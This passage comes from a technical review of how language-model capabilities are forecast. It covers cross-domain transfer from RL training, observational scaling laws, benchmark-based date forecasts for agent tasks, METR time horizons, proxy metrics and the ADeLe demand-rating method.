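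Transfer is easier to find between similar tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning on 1,700 coding tasks improved Kimi K2.7 Code, a Chinese coding model, by 4.7 to 20 points on six outside benchmarks. All six test coding, so the results show that the model learned more than its training tasks, but not that coding practice improves other abilities.

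*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports transfer between slightly less similar tasks. A model trained to predict how a computer's command line responds to commands also made better predictions for software engineering (by 11.5 points), web search (11.8) and calls to external tools (5.0). The developers interpret this as general knowledge of how environments respond to actions. However, the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, which is very little time to learn anything new.

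### Why some gains carry over and others don't

A fast gain may mean that training has brought out an ability the model already had. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suspect that this explains the pattern they found. Mathematics, code and science are common in the text that models are first trained on, so almost any further training may help a model use the abilities it already has in these subjects. They cite experiments in which even uninformative rewards raised mathematics scores. If they are right, a higher mathematics score after training on code doesn't show that coding ability improves mathematical ability, because the score could rise without any change in the underlying capability.

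Cheng, Huang and colleagues propose a more precise mechanism. In their account, a language model first picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to pick the strategies that worked on the training problems, both on those problems and on new ones that resemble them.

Suppose a model picks strategy A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time, and that only A and B work on the training problems. In the limiting case that the researchers analyse, training eliminates C and leaves the ratio of A to B unchanged, so the model picks A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%. If the model succeeds whenever it picks a suitable strategy, its success rate rises from 30% to 37.5% on a similar new task that needs B, and falls from 20% to zero on one that needs C. The training scores don't show whether performance on a new task will improve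 or get worse.

Some of this is visible in real models. The researchers collected 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions before training and another 16 after, then sorted the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7. About 13% of the later answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the 16 earlier ones, though it may have been rare before training rather than new.

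Training raised the model's success rate on AIME 2024 problems from 16% to 33% when it had one attempt at each. With 1,024 attempts, the share solved at least once fell from 90% to 83%, a loss of two of the 30 problems. A similar narrowing may explain these results. But training doesn't always narrow what a model can solve. On a planning puzzle that the untrained model rarely solved, the share solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%.

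*Gym-V* (2026), which measured transfer between six kinds of visual puzzle, similarly attributes its worst losses to training that taught a default strategy that was wrong for the other puzzles. Training on logic puzzles raised cognition scores by 11 points, but training on cognition puzzles raised logic scores by only 5.8. This difference is easier to explain if logic is a component of the cognition tasks than if both depend on one general ability. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training in other domains disturbed a small Qwen model's mathematics and science more than its logic and puzzles. Together with the six-domain results, this suggests that mathematics and science scores are easier to raise or lower.

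Even when gains carry over to other abilities, they are harder to forecast. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted curves to Qwen's scores over 200 training steps and extended them to step 350, which takes nearly twice as much computation to reach. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning.

### A causal order inferred from leaderboard data

Training experiments are expensive, so *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) looks for causes in existing scores. The data come from a public leaderboard of 4,576 models and six benchmarks. Most of the models are versions of a few *base models* that people have fine-tuned (trained further) for their own purposes, and the paper treats each fine-tuning as an intervention.

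Jin and colleagues looked for a causal order among abilities that would hold across several base models. Ability A comes before ability C in this order if fine-tuning that changes A also changes C, but fine-tuning that changes C doesn't change A. They found a chain from general reasoning to instruction following to mathematics. A one-point rise in the instruction factor adds an estimated 0.27 to 0.31 points to mathematics in Meta's Llama models, and 0.54 to 0.59 in Qwen models.

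This reading assumes, among other things, that abilities produce scores in the same way for every base model. That assumption clearly failed for three of the eight most common base models, and Jin and colleagues dropped a fourth because the causal model fitted better without it. The chain therefore describes only the remaining four.

The method also works only if the separate influences on each ability are roughly independent. That is doubtful, because a developer who trains a model for mathematics may well train it to follow instructions at the same time. This joint training could then look like a causal link, the same confusion that makes the contingent world look deep. The method also cannot represent two abilities that correlate without either causing the other, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge.

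When the researchers added two smaller base models, the first factor came to represent a trade-off between general and specialised skills instead of general reasoning, although the link from instruction-following to mathematics remained. When they removed models that fine-tuning had made worse on average, general reasoning varied much less and the causal model fitted less well. Much of the evidence for a general ability at the top of the chain may therefore come from damaged models. Even if damage can lower every score, an improvement would not necessarily raise them all. When applied to three mathematics exams, the method placed college mathematics before the elementary and high-school levels.

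Jin and colleagues tested one link directly by fine-tuning models on IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark. The table gives the models' scores in per cent before and after fine-tuning.

| Base model | Following instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 → 50 | 5 → 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 → 50 | 23 → 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 → 55 | 29 → 32 |
| Gemma-2-9B (not in the causal model) | 16 → 63 | 13 → 12 |

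Jin and colleagues take the Qwen results as support for the link. But their estimated weights imply that mathematics scores should have risen by 9 or 10 points for each of the first three models, and they actually rose by 0, 5 and 3. The results would be hard to interpret in any case, because training on the benchmark itself may have taught the models to pass IFEval without making them much better at following instructions in general.

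Another of their results needs no causal assumptions and matters more for forecasting. They hid some of the scores of models based on Qwen2.5-14B and predicted them in two ways, from the whole leaderboard and from other models with the same base. The smaller, same-base sample gave more accurate predictions for 19 of the 20 possible sets of three known benchmarks. When the known benchmarks were those for instructions, general reasoning and science, the typical error fell from 12.4 points to 7.0. The relationship between a battery and a target score therefore differs between base models, and one fitted on today's models may not hold for the next generation.

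### Results that would favour each world

In the deep world, training one ability should improve unrelated ones at roughly the same rate, with any base model and training method, and on hard tasks as well as easy ones. In the contingent world, only the trained ability should improve. The experimental results fall in between, but on hard or unfamiliar tasks they are closer to the contingent world.

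They are also limited because nearly all of them gave fairly small models a short period of extra training, and the first, much longer stage of training could work differently. Burnham points out that early language models, trained only to predict web text, overtook specialised systems on many language tasks at once, which looked like evidence for the deep world. AlphaGo, which was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, looked like evidence for the contingent one.

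Burnham proposes testing models on a benchmark that measures something unusual and that has not leaked into their training data. If the scores follow the first component closely, that is evidence for the deep world, because no developer would have paid to train that ability separately. Otherwise, the result favours the contingent world. But outsiders don't know what the models trained on, so they can't be sure that the benchmark measures something unusual. The comparison would also need models of similar age and size.

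Burnham suggested this test but did not run it. Epoch AI's comparison of correlations within and between kinds of benchmark can't replace the test, because the comparison used existing benchmarks, which developers may well have trained for.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues wrote new logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, and gave them to two models built on Qwen2.5-32B. One model was trained mainly on mathematics and the other on six domains, including puzzles of this type. The mathematics model did better on AIME 2024, by 47.5% to 34.9%, but scored only 0.5% on the puzzles, against 45.2% for the other model. Unfamiliarity with the answer format may explain part of the puzzle gap, but strength in mathematics evidently did not produce a high puzzle score.

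## Predicting emergent and agentic abilities from ordinary benchmarks

A forecast from benchmark scores can succeed even if improving one ability does nothing for the others, as long as the scores keep rising together. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, May 2024) was the first large test of whether they do so reliably. It examined 77 public models from 21 families and checked whether the weaker models' results would have predicted those of the stronger ones. The targets were considered hard to predict. Some were tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, and others were tests of *agents*, models that work through a task in many steps and react to what happens.

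An ordinary *scaling law* relates a model's performance to its training compute, the number of calculations used to train it. A company can fit one by training the same kind of model at several sizes. Outsiders rarely have enough data to do this. A typical family of models, built to one recipe in different sizes, has only three to five members, and some families perform better than others with the same compute. Ruan and colleagues pooled the families by using benchmark scores in place of compute. They called the result an *observational scaling law* because fitting it requires only observations of existing models.

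### Three steps from a battery to a target

The first step reduces each model's scores to a few numbers. Ruan and colleagues used eight benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. Three principal components captured about 97% of the variation in scores, and the first alone captured nearly 80%. The first is roughly an average of everything, the second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third is mostly programming. If *S* is the list of a model's three component scores, its score on benchmark *i* is approximately

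*B*ᵢ ≈ *γ*ᵢ · *S*

where *γ*ᵢ is the list of that benchmark's weights on the three components.

The second step relates the components to training compute *C* within each family:

*S* ≈ *θ* log *C* + *ν*

Each family has its own *θ* and *ν*, which describe how efficiently it turns compute into ability. For the first component, this straight line accounted for more than 90% of the variation within a family.

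The third step fits an S-shaped curve from the components to the accuracy *Y* on the target task:

*Y* ≈ σ(*β* · *S* + *α*)

Here *β* and *α* are the same for every family, so all the models help to locate the curve.

Together, the steps allow a forecast of how much compute an ability requires, though not of when it will appear. Ruan and colleagues express any model's ability as the compute that a model in Meta's Llama 2 family would need to match it. Their curve for accuracy at unscrambling words is σ(2.00 log₁₀ *C* − 6.11), with *C* in units of 10²¹ calculations. It predicts 9% accuracy for the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters and used 84 units, and 44% for the largest, which used 840. Reaching 90% would take about 14,000 units, 17 times as much as the largest model used.

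### What the 2024 test found

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, and tested them on the 30 that used more. The four main tasks were unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. On all four, the curves from the weaker models predicted the rise in the stronger models' performance, and much more accurately than curves based on compute alone. This advantage rarely depended on where the researchers split the data. Over a range of splits, the three components gave much lower error in seven of the eight set-ups tested.

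They also published their fitted equations before newer models came out. By September 2024, developers had released 20 more models that the researchers could test, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than most of the original models. The forecasts for the emergent tasks held up well. Those for school mathematics without step-by-step reasoning were somewhat off but followed the general trend. This is better evidence than the original split, because nobody could have adjusted the method to fit models that did not exist yet.

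For agents, the researchers used two collections of tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They held out the top tenth of models on each: GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The predictions were accurate even though the held-out models scored more than 10 points higher than the ones used for fitting. When they held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench instead, the predictions were somewhat too low.

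### How hard the test was

GPT-4's agent scores were predicted from its own scores on the ordinary benchmarks. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so those benchmark scores could not be estimated from compute, and the forecast could not have been made before GPT-4 existed. An evaluator who wants a warning before training needs to predict from compute and know which family the future model will resemble.

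The tests on emergent tasks come closer to a real forecast, but many of the weaker models could already do these tasks a little. Ruan and colleagues describe the models in their fitting data as only slightly above chance. For the arithmetic tasks, their usual split left so many near-perfect models in the fitting data that prediction was trivial, so they cut the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value. On their published curve for subtraction, a Llama 2 model at the new limit still has an accuracy of 16%, and one at the old limit has 84%. The fitting data therefore probably included the beginning of the rise. Forecasting the rest of a rise is easier than forecasting that one will happen, and on the Persian task, where few models were above chance, the margins of uncertainty were wider.

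The target tasks also resembled tests in the battery. Programming had a large weight in both agent forecasts, and the battery included a programming test. The researchers did remove school mathematics from the battery before predicting arithmetic. The forecast did not match the trend for one other task, writing words in a phonetic alphabet, which had little in common with any of the benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the battery may not have covered the skill this task needs. That would be a real example of the omitted sub-skill problem.

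The fitted weights are a reason not to read these curves as lists of components. In the equation for three-digit subtraction, the largest weight (34.3) belongs to a multilingual test of identifying what a pronoun refers to. Programming comes next (20.4), and an English test of the same pronoun skill has a negative weight (−8.0). It seems unlikely that understanding pronouns in several languages helps a model subtract, or that understanding them in English hinders it. More likely, this combination of scores happens to separate model families whose training data suited arithmetic from those whose data didn't. If so, the accuracy of the forecast gives little support to the shared-component view.

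Every model in the study predates models trained to reason at length before answering, which began to reach the public in late 2024. Ruan and colleagues list using more computation when answering among the things their method did not yet cover.

### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

Even within one model family, some scores are much harder to extrapolate than others. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined why this is so for multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five model families and 12 benchmarks.

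A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a question, and the probability of the right answer rises quite predictably with compute. But to compute a multiple-choice score, the evaluator keeps only the probabilities of the listed options, rescales them, and checks whether the right option has the highest one. The score therefore also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. The invented figures below illustrate this for one question with two options.

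| Model | Probability of right option | Probability of wrong option | Right option's share | Scored as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.01 | 67% | Correct |
| Medium | 0.04 | 0.05 | 44% | Wrong |
| Large | 0.08 | 0.06 | 57% | Correct |

The probability of the right option doubles with each larger model, yet the answer goes from correct to wrong and back to correct, because larger models also become better at producing plausible wrong answers.

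Schaeffer and colleagues measured how strongly scores on each question correlated with compute. On a school science test, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 using the raw probability of the right answer. Only 40% did when that probability was rescaled relative to the listed options, and scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The Brier score, which gives graded credit, did not restore it. So the smoother scoring rules that Schaeffer's earlier work recommended don't always make a capability predictable, because a smooth rule can still depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options.

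The study explains errors in forecasts but makes no forecasts of its own. It suggests also predicting the probabilities of the wrong options, which the researchers think may be possible. The problem arises only in tests with listed options. An agent fixing software has no such list, but many of the batteries used to predict its success consist of multiple-choice questions.

### Forecasts with dates

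Policymakers usually want to know when a capability will emerge. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of forecasting a target benchmark score from release date or compute. The simplest fit a curve directly from one of these inputs to the score. The others first predict a measure of general ability, then use it to predict the score. That measure is either the first principal component of a battery or the *Elo rating* from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one.

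They back-tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, fitting each method to earlier releases and predicting the best models among later ones. These are the typical (root-mean-square) errors, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First component of the battery | 0.105 | 0.082 |

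Using the battery reduced the error of a date-based forecast by about a third. This result favours the battery, but there were few leading models to predict, and some test periods lasted only two months. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer forecasts.

They used Elo ratings for their real forecasts because many leading models lacked scores on the battery. In February 2025, they published predictions for three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs to fix; Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges; and RE-Bench, which tests machine learning research engineering and scores a human expert at 1. For the first two, they made one forecast for models running in a simple program and another for models in the best published set-up.

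| Benchmark | January 2026, simple set-up | January 2026, best set-up | Date of a high score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume the best set-up.

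The last SWE-bench milestone before January 2026 in *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) is Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, for which Anthropic reported a score of 80.9%. The higher forecast was therefore about six points too high, slightly less than the method's typical error in the back-test. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecasts to be too low, because their method didn't account for the new reasoning models. The lower forecast is harder to judge because it applies to the researchers' own simple program, and Anthropic used a different one.

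An 11-month forecast that lands within six points is a good result, but one benchmark can't show whether the method is reliable. The result also provides little evidence about sub-skills, because an Elo rating measures which answers people prefer and the rest of the method is a trend over time. The program used to run the model matters more than the forecasting method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in the researchers' simple program and 62% in the best public one. An evaluator who correctly forecasts the first figure will still underestimate what someone with the better program can achieve by nearly 30 points.

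The date intervals are also wide. The RE-Bench interval covers nearly eight years, so almost any outcome would be consistent with it.

### A single capability scale

Trends over time are easier to extend on a scale that doesn't run out. Any one benchmark is too hard for early models and too easy for later ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Their equation for a model's score on a benchmark is

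score = σ(*a*(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is now the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise. This is item response theory applied to whole benchmarks, with no guessing rate.

Ho and colleagues then compared the scale with an external measure, the *time horizon* estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it can complete at a given success rate. The researchers fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models METR had evaluated and tested it on the rest. The line accounted for 85% of the variation (*R*² = 0.85).

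Most of the battery's individual benchmarks predicted performance on long tasks less well than the whole battery did, with a median of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified did worse than predicting the average, even though many of METR's tasks also involve software. As with Ruan's agent results, though, these predictions were for existing models that had already been tested on the benchmarks.

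The fitted equation gives the horizon in minutes as exp(3.69*C* − 4.58), where *C* is capability. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, which gives about three hours. The best models had been gaining 0.55 units a year, enough to double the horizon roughly every four months. Extending that trend to October 2028 gives a capability of about 4.4, for which the researchers estimate a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be weeks of 168 hours, because the equation gives about 1,900 hours for a capability of 4.4, which is nearly a year of full-time work.

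Small errors in estimated capability cause large errors in the predicted horizon. A difference of 0.2 units doubles the predicted horizon, and the ten best models at the time were all within about 0.2 units of each other.

Ho and colleagues also found that a forecast made with the same straight line in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, most likely because reasoning models arrived just after that date. They chose the date as the worst case, so the small error is encouraging. But they found that progress had nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, and no one could have predicted this from the earlier scores.

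They built a detector for such accelerations and tested it on simulated data. It typically detected a doubling in speed two to three months after it began. When there was no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the detector only as a prompt for further investigation.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts an index value into an expected score, so a forecast of the index also gives forecasts for dozens of benchmarks. When the index launched, Epoch AI estimated that a five-point gain corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

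The curves are least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues explain that when nearly every model scores close to zero, the data lie on the flat part of the curve and the method tends to overestimate the benchmark's difficulty. A forecaster who relies on that estimate will expect the capability too late. The scale also misses specialities such as "Claudiness". Claude models did better than their capability scores implied on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test of recognising places in images, while Gemini models showed the reverse pattern.

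### Back-tests on newer models

The models that Ruan and colleagues studied are now very old by the field's standards, so it matters whether the pattern holds in current ones. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores on 133 benchmarks for 84 leading models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Two numbers per model accounted for over 90% of the variation in scores on the benchmarks that models had in common. The paper's method, BenchPress, estimates those two numbers from whatever scores a model has and uses them to predict the missing ones.

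To simulate new releases, they fitted the method for each of 27 models using only data from before that model came out, then gave it five of the model's own scores. Half of the predictions for the remaining scores were within 4.83 points, which is impressive given that changing the testing software alone can move a score by more than five points. The method did worse on benchmarks with few results and models with few similar predecessors.

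BenchPress can save an evaluator a lot of money, but it gives no more lead time than Ruan's agent predictions. It needs five scores from the new model and scores from other models on the target benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that a predictable benchmark may still be worth running, because the results can reveal where a model fails.

Predictions from only one known score are far worse. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) used scores on SWE-bench Verified to predict scores on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, for 34 models available by March 2026. The typical error was 8.2 points. For a model that scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified, the paper's equation predicts 87% on GPQA, with a 95% range of about 71% to 104%, which is too wide to be very useful. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out in April after the equation was final, scored 2.9 points higher on GPQA than the equation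 predicted.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasts of the score that a developer can attain with a given amount of initial training compute. The attainable score is the level that 98% of models with that compute fall below, which allows for differences in how models are trained further. With 10²⁴ calculations, for example, it is 83% on following instructions and 54% on hard competition mathematics.

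They fitted these limits to models from one period and tested them on models from the next. The share of new models below the limit missed the intended 98% by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a limit that ignored compute. Even a two-point error is larger than it sounds, because if 96% of models fall below the limit instead of 98%, twice as many exceed it as the forecaster allowed for. The test covered only the range of compute used by the earlier models, so it checked whether the relationship lasts over time, not whether it extends to larger models.

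On four of the six benchmarks, the limits stayed roughly the same, but in mathematics, new models kept exceeding them. The compute needed for a given mathematics score was falling, so an evaluator using an old curve would have predicted that the capability would arrive later than it did. Developers had also been using reinforcement learning most heavily in mathematics, and Zhang and colleagues note that a new training recipe would produce this pattern.

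### Signals from small models

All of these methods have trouble when current models score zero on the target. One method listed in the survey by Berti and colleagues, PassUntil, has a model attempt a problem repeatedly until it succeeds. This can distinguish a success rate of one in 10,000 from one in a million, when an ordinary test would record both as zero. Another approach is to use a *proxy task*, an easier task on which small models' results correlate with large models' results on the target.

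Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, kept the target task but changed the measurement. A small model's accuracy on reasoning problems is nearly useless for predicting how well larger models will reason. As a 1-billion-parameter model trained for longer, its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems drifted downwards, while larger models improved. The researchers therefore showed the small model a solution written by a leading model and measured how well it predicted each next piece of it, rather than asking it for an answer.

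The rBridge measure multiplies the small model's error on each piece, −log *p*, by the leading model's confidence in that piece. A step such as "divide both sides by 3" should therefore count for more than the numbering of the steps. On this measure, the small model improved steadily even while its answers stayed wrong.

Across six reasoning benchmarks, rBridge scores from the small model predicted the accuracy of models with 13 and 32 billion parameters to within about 1.3 to 1.5 points on average. Koh and colleagues had 15 saved versions of each model from the same training data. They fitted the relationship between the small model's scores and the large model's accuracy on some versions, then tested it on the others. This was easier than a real forecast because it required a large model that had already been trained. In a more realistic test, they fitted the relationship on one set of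 training data and applied it to another, for which they needed only the small model. The error was again low, but limited resources meant they tried this with only one alternative data set and a target model of 7 billion parameters.

The measure did not work well for comparing different kinds of model. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tried to rank 18 finished reasoning models from six families on six hard benchmarks. The rankings from rBridge had an average correlation of only 0.33 with the true rankings, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on the models' error on ordinary web text.

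Patel and colleagues did much better by combining many measurements. They too had each model read expert solutions, but they recorded ten statistics, such as how often the expert's next word was among the model's top five guesses. They averaged each statistic in eight ways, some of which gave more weight to rare words or to places where the model was unsure. They used four of the benchmarks to learn how to combine the resulting 80 *proxy metrics*, then ranked the models on the other two. The average correlation rose to 0.81. These metrics form a kind of battery, but they measure small signs of competence on the target task rather than general sub-skills. The method predicts how models will rank, but not their scores or when a capability will emerge.

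Their other experiment comes closest to giving a warning. They used saved versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, from the first 80,000 steps of its training to predict its accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. Forecasts from the proxy metrics had an average error of 0.024 over ten benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.055 for forecasts from training compute and 0.059 for forecasts from the error on web text. The proxy metrics gave the most accurate forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks, but their worst error was 0.069, while the other two methods each had errors of about 0.13.

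These forecasts gave real lead time, because more than 90% of the training remained. But all ten benchmarks were fairly easy multiple-choice tests, and the forecasts covered a single training run. On harder reasoning benchmarks, Patel and colleagues showed that the proxy metrics followed a predictable curve, but they did not forecast accuracy, and they have not yet tried the method on agent tasks.

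## Predicting success on new tasks from eighteen rated abilities

ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") predicts whether a particular model will answer a particular question correctly, using ratings of what the question demands. Most forecasts of benchmark performance instead predict a model's average score, which is little help in predicting its result on any single question. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues first described the method in a 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and *Nature* published the final version in April 2026.

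Like a measurement layout, ADeLe compares a system's abilities with a task's demands. But it doesn't need new equations for each battery, because the same written scales apply to any question in text form.

### Rating the questions and the models

Eleven of the 18 scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other minds. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to natural science. The other two are *atypicality*, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or online, and *volume*, which reflects how long a competent person would need to finish it. These two matter because a question can be easy or hard for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to test. A model may have memorised a common question, and a question made of ten easy sums gives it ten chances to make a mistake. A nineteenth number measures how hard the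 answer is to guess, so a question with four options gets 75 out of 100.

Each scale has a written guide, called a rubric, that describes six levels of demand, from 0 to "5 or more", with three examples of each level. As a rule of thumb, each step up should cut the number of people who could answer by a factor of ten, so about one person in 1,000 could meet a demand at level 4. This is supposed to make a 4 for logic comparable with a 4 for chemistry.

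But the levels depend on judgement, and at least one of the paper's examples doesn't fit the rule. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the person tested has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest the test may be level 4 for modelling other minds, but most five-year-olds pass it.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, used every scale to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 questions for each scale, with three people rating each question. The average agreement between their ratings was 0.83, on an index where 0.7 counts as good. The researchers then discussed their differences to reach a consensus, and GPT-4o's average agreement with that consensus was 0.86.

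To profile a model, the researchers run it on all the questions. To measure its knowledge of natural science, they use only the questions on which no other demand is rated higher than that one, and plot the share of correct answers at each level. The model's ability is the level at which it would get half of the questions right. Llama-3.1-405B, the largest Meta model in the study, has an ability of 4.3. Adding hundreds of harder questions would lower its average score but barely change the 4.3, because the success rate at each level would stay the same. The 4.3 also doesn't depend on other models' results, as it would in factor analysis, which is the team's main objection to that method.

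The final step is to train a separate predictor for each model, using a *random forest*, which combines many simple decision trees. The predictor learns from each past question's 19 demand ratings and whether the model answered it correctly, then estimates the model's chance of success on a new question. It doesn't use the ability profile, so the main results on prediction are evidence that the demand ratings are informative, and only indirect evidence for the profiles.

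### One question worked through

One of the rated questions is about a 58-year-old man and probably comes from a benchmark of medical calculations. GPT-4o rated its demands at 5 for knowledge of applied science (which includes medicine), 4 for knowledge of natural science, 3 for logical reasoning and 2 for quantitative reasoning.

In this example with invented profiles, Model A is large and knows a lot, while Model B is smaller but trained to reason at length. The last two columns give the chance of meeting each demand taken alone, σ(ability − demand), as in a measurement layout.

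| Demand | Level | A's ability | B's ability | A's chance | B's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied science | 5 | 5 | 3 | 50% | 12% |
| Natural science | 4 | 5 | 3 | 73% | 27% |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 4 | 5 | 73% | 88% |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 4 | 5 | 88% | 95% |

Model A should do better because, going by the profiles, Model B reasons well enough but doesn't know enough medicine. On a level 5 logic puzzle that needed no special knowledge, Model B would do better, by 50% to 27%.

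The overall chance of success depends on how the demands combine. Averaging the four chances gives 71% for Model A and 56% for Model B. Multiplying them gives 24% and 3%. The profiles show which model is more likely to succeed, but not how likely either is to succeed. A predictor trained on real results can learn those probabilities.

### How well the predictions did

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models: six from OpenAI, five from Meta's Llama family and four from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They judged the predictions in two ways.

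The first measure, *AUROC*, is another name for discrimination, which Hardy and colleagues used to compare factor structures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose the predictor gives 90% and 60% to two questions that the model gets right, and 70% and 20% to two that it gets wrong. The success has the higher probability in three of the four pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 0.75.

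*Calibration* is how closely predicted probabilities match actual success rates. If a well-calibrated predictor gives a model a 70% chance of success on each of 1,000 questions, the model should get about 700 right. The researchers measured calibration error by sorting predictions into ten bands, comparing the average prediction in each band with the actual success rate, and averaging the gaps. A well-calibrated predictor may still be unable to tell which questions the model is more likely to get right. For example, a predictor that gave every question the model's overall success rate would have a calibration error close to zero on similar questions, but an AUROC of 0.5.

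The main baseline was a small Llama model fine-tuned to read each question and predict whether the tested model would get it right. The table's averages give more weight to models that got more questions right.

| New questions from | AUROC, demand ratings | AUROC, fine-tuned model | Calibration error, demand ratings | Calibration error, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
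| Unseen tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.022 | 0.075 |
| Unseen benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.037 | 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the predictor based on ratings and the fine-tuned model rank questions equally well. The ratings-based predictor does slightly better on unseen tasks, and its lead grows on unseen benchmarks. Its advantage in calibration is larger. On unseen benchmarks, its probabilities were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 12 for the fine-tuned model. Once the ratings exist, training the ratings-based predictor takes four seconds on a laptop processor, while training the fine-tuned model takes 300 hours on a graphics processor.

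A third predictor, which used only a numerical summary of each question's words, fell to 0.48 on unseen benchmarks. The wording patterns it had learned from familiar benchmarks did not help on new ones.

In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of the paper's co-authors calls the gain in AUROC on unseen tasks marginal, though statistically significant. The co-author suggests that harder questions would increase the gain, which is plausible but untested.

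"Unseen tasks" are also less novel than they sound, because 14 of the 63 tasks are subject areas from a single benchmark, MMLU-Pro. A predictor tested on MMLU-Pro's physics questions may well have been trained on its chemistry and engineering questions, which have the same format. Unseen benchmarks are therefore a fairer test of whether the scales are general.

On unseen benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.826 for GPT-4o but averaged only 0.70 for the six models trained to reason at length before answering, compared with 0.68 for the fine-tuned predictor. For o1, the strongest model in the study, the two methods scored almost the same (0.710 and 0.704). Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of very hard questions and to benchmarks whose combinations of demands barely overlap. Since nearly all leading models now reason at length, 0.70 is probably a better guide than the overall average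 to how well the method predicts current systems' success.

In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues also predicted success directly from the ability profiles, without training a predictor. They calculated the chance of meeting each of the 18 demands, as in the table of invented profiles, included the chance of guessing correctly as a nineteenth number, and combined all 19. An ordinary average gave an AUROC of 0.741. A geometric mean, which gives more weight to a very low chance, gave 0.738, and a compromise between the two gave 0.757.

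They take the success of the compromise as a sign that a large shortfall in one ability matters more than surpluses in the others. But the differences are too small to tell whether strong abilities can make up for weak ones or whether a task requires a sufficient level of every ability. Even the compromise had a calibration error of about 11 percentage points, so a profile alone is a fairly rough guide.

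### Benchmarks that miss their targets

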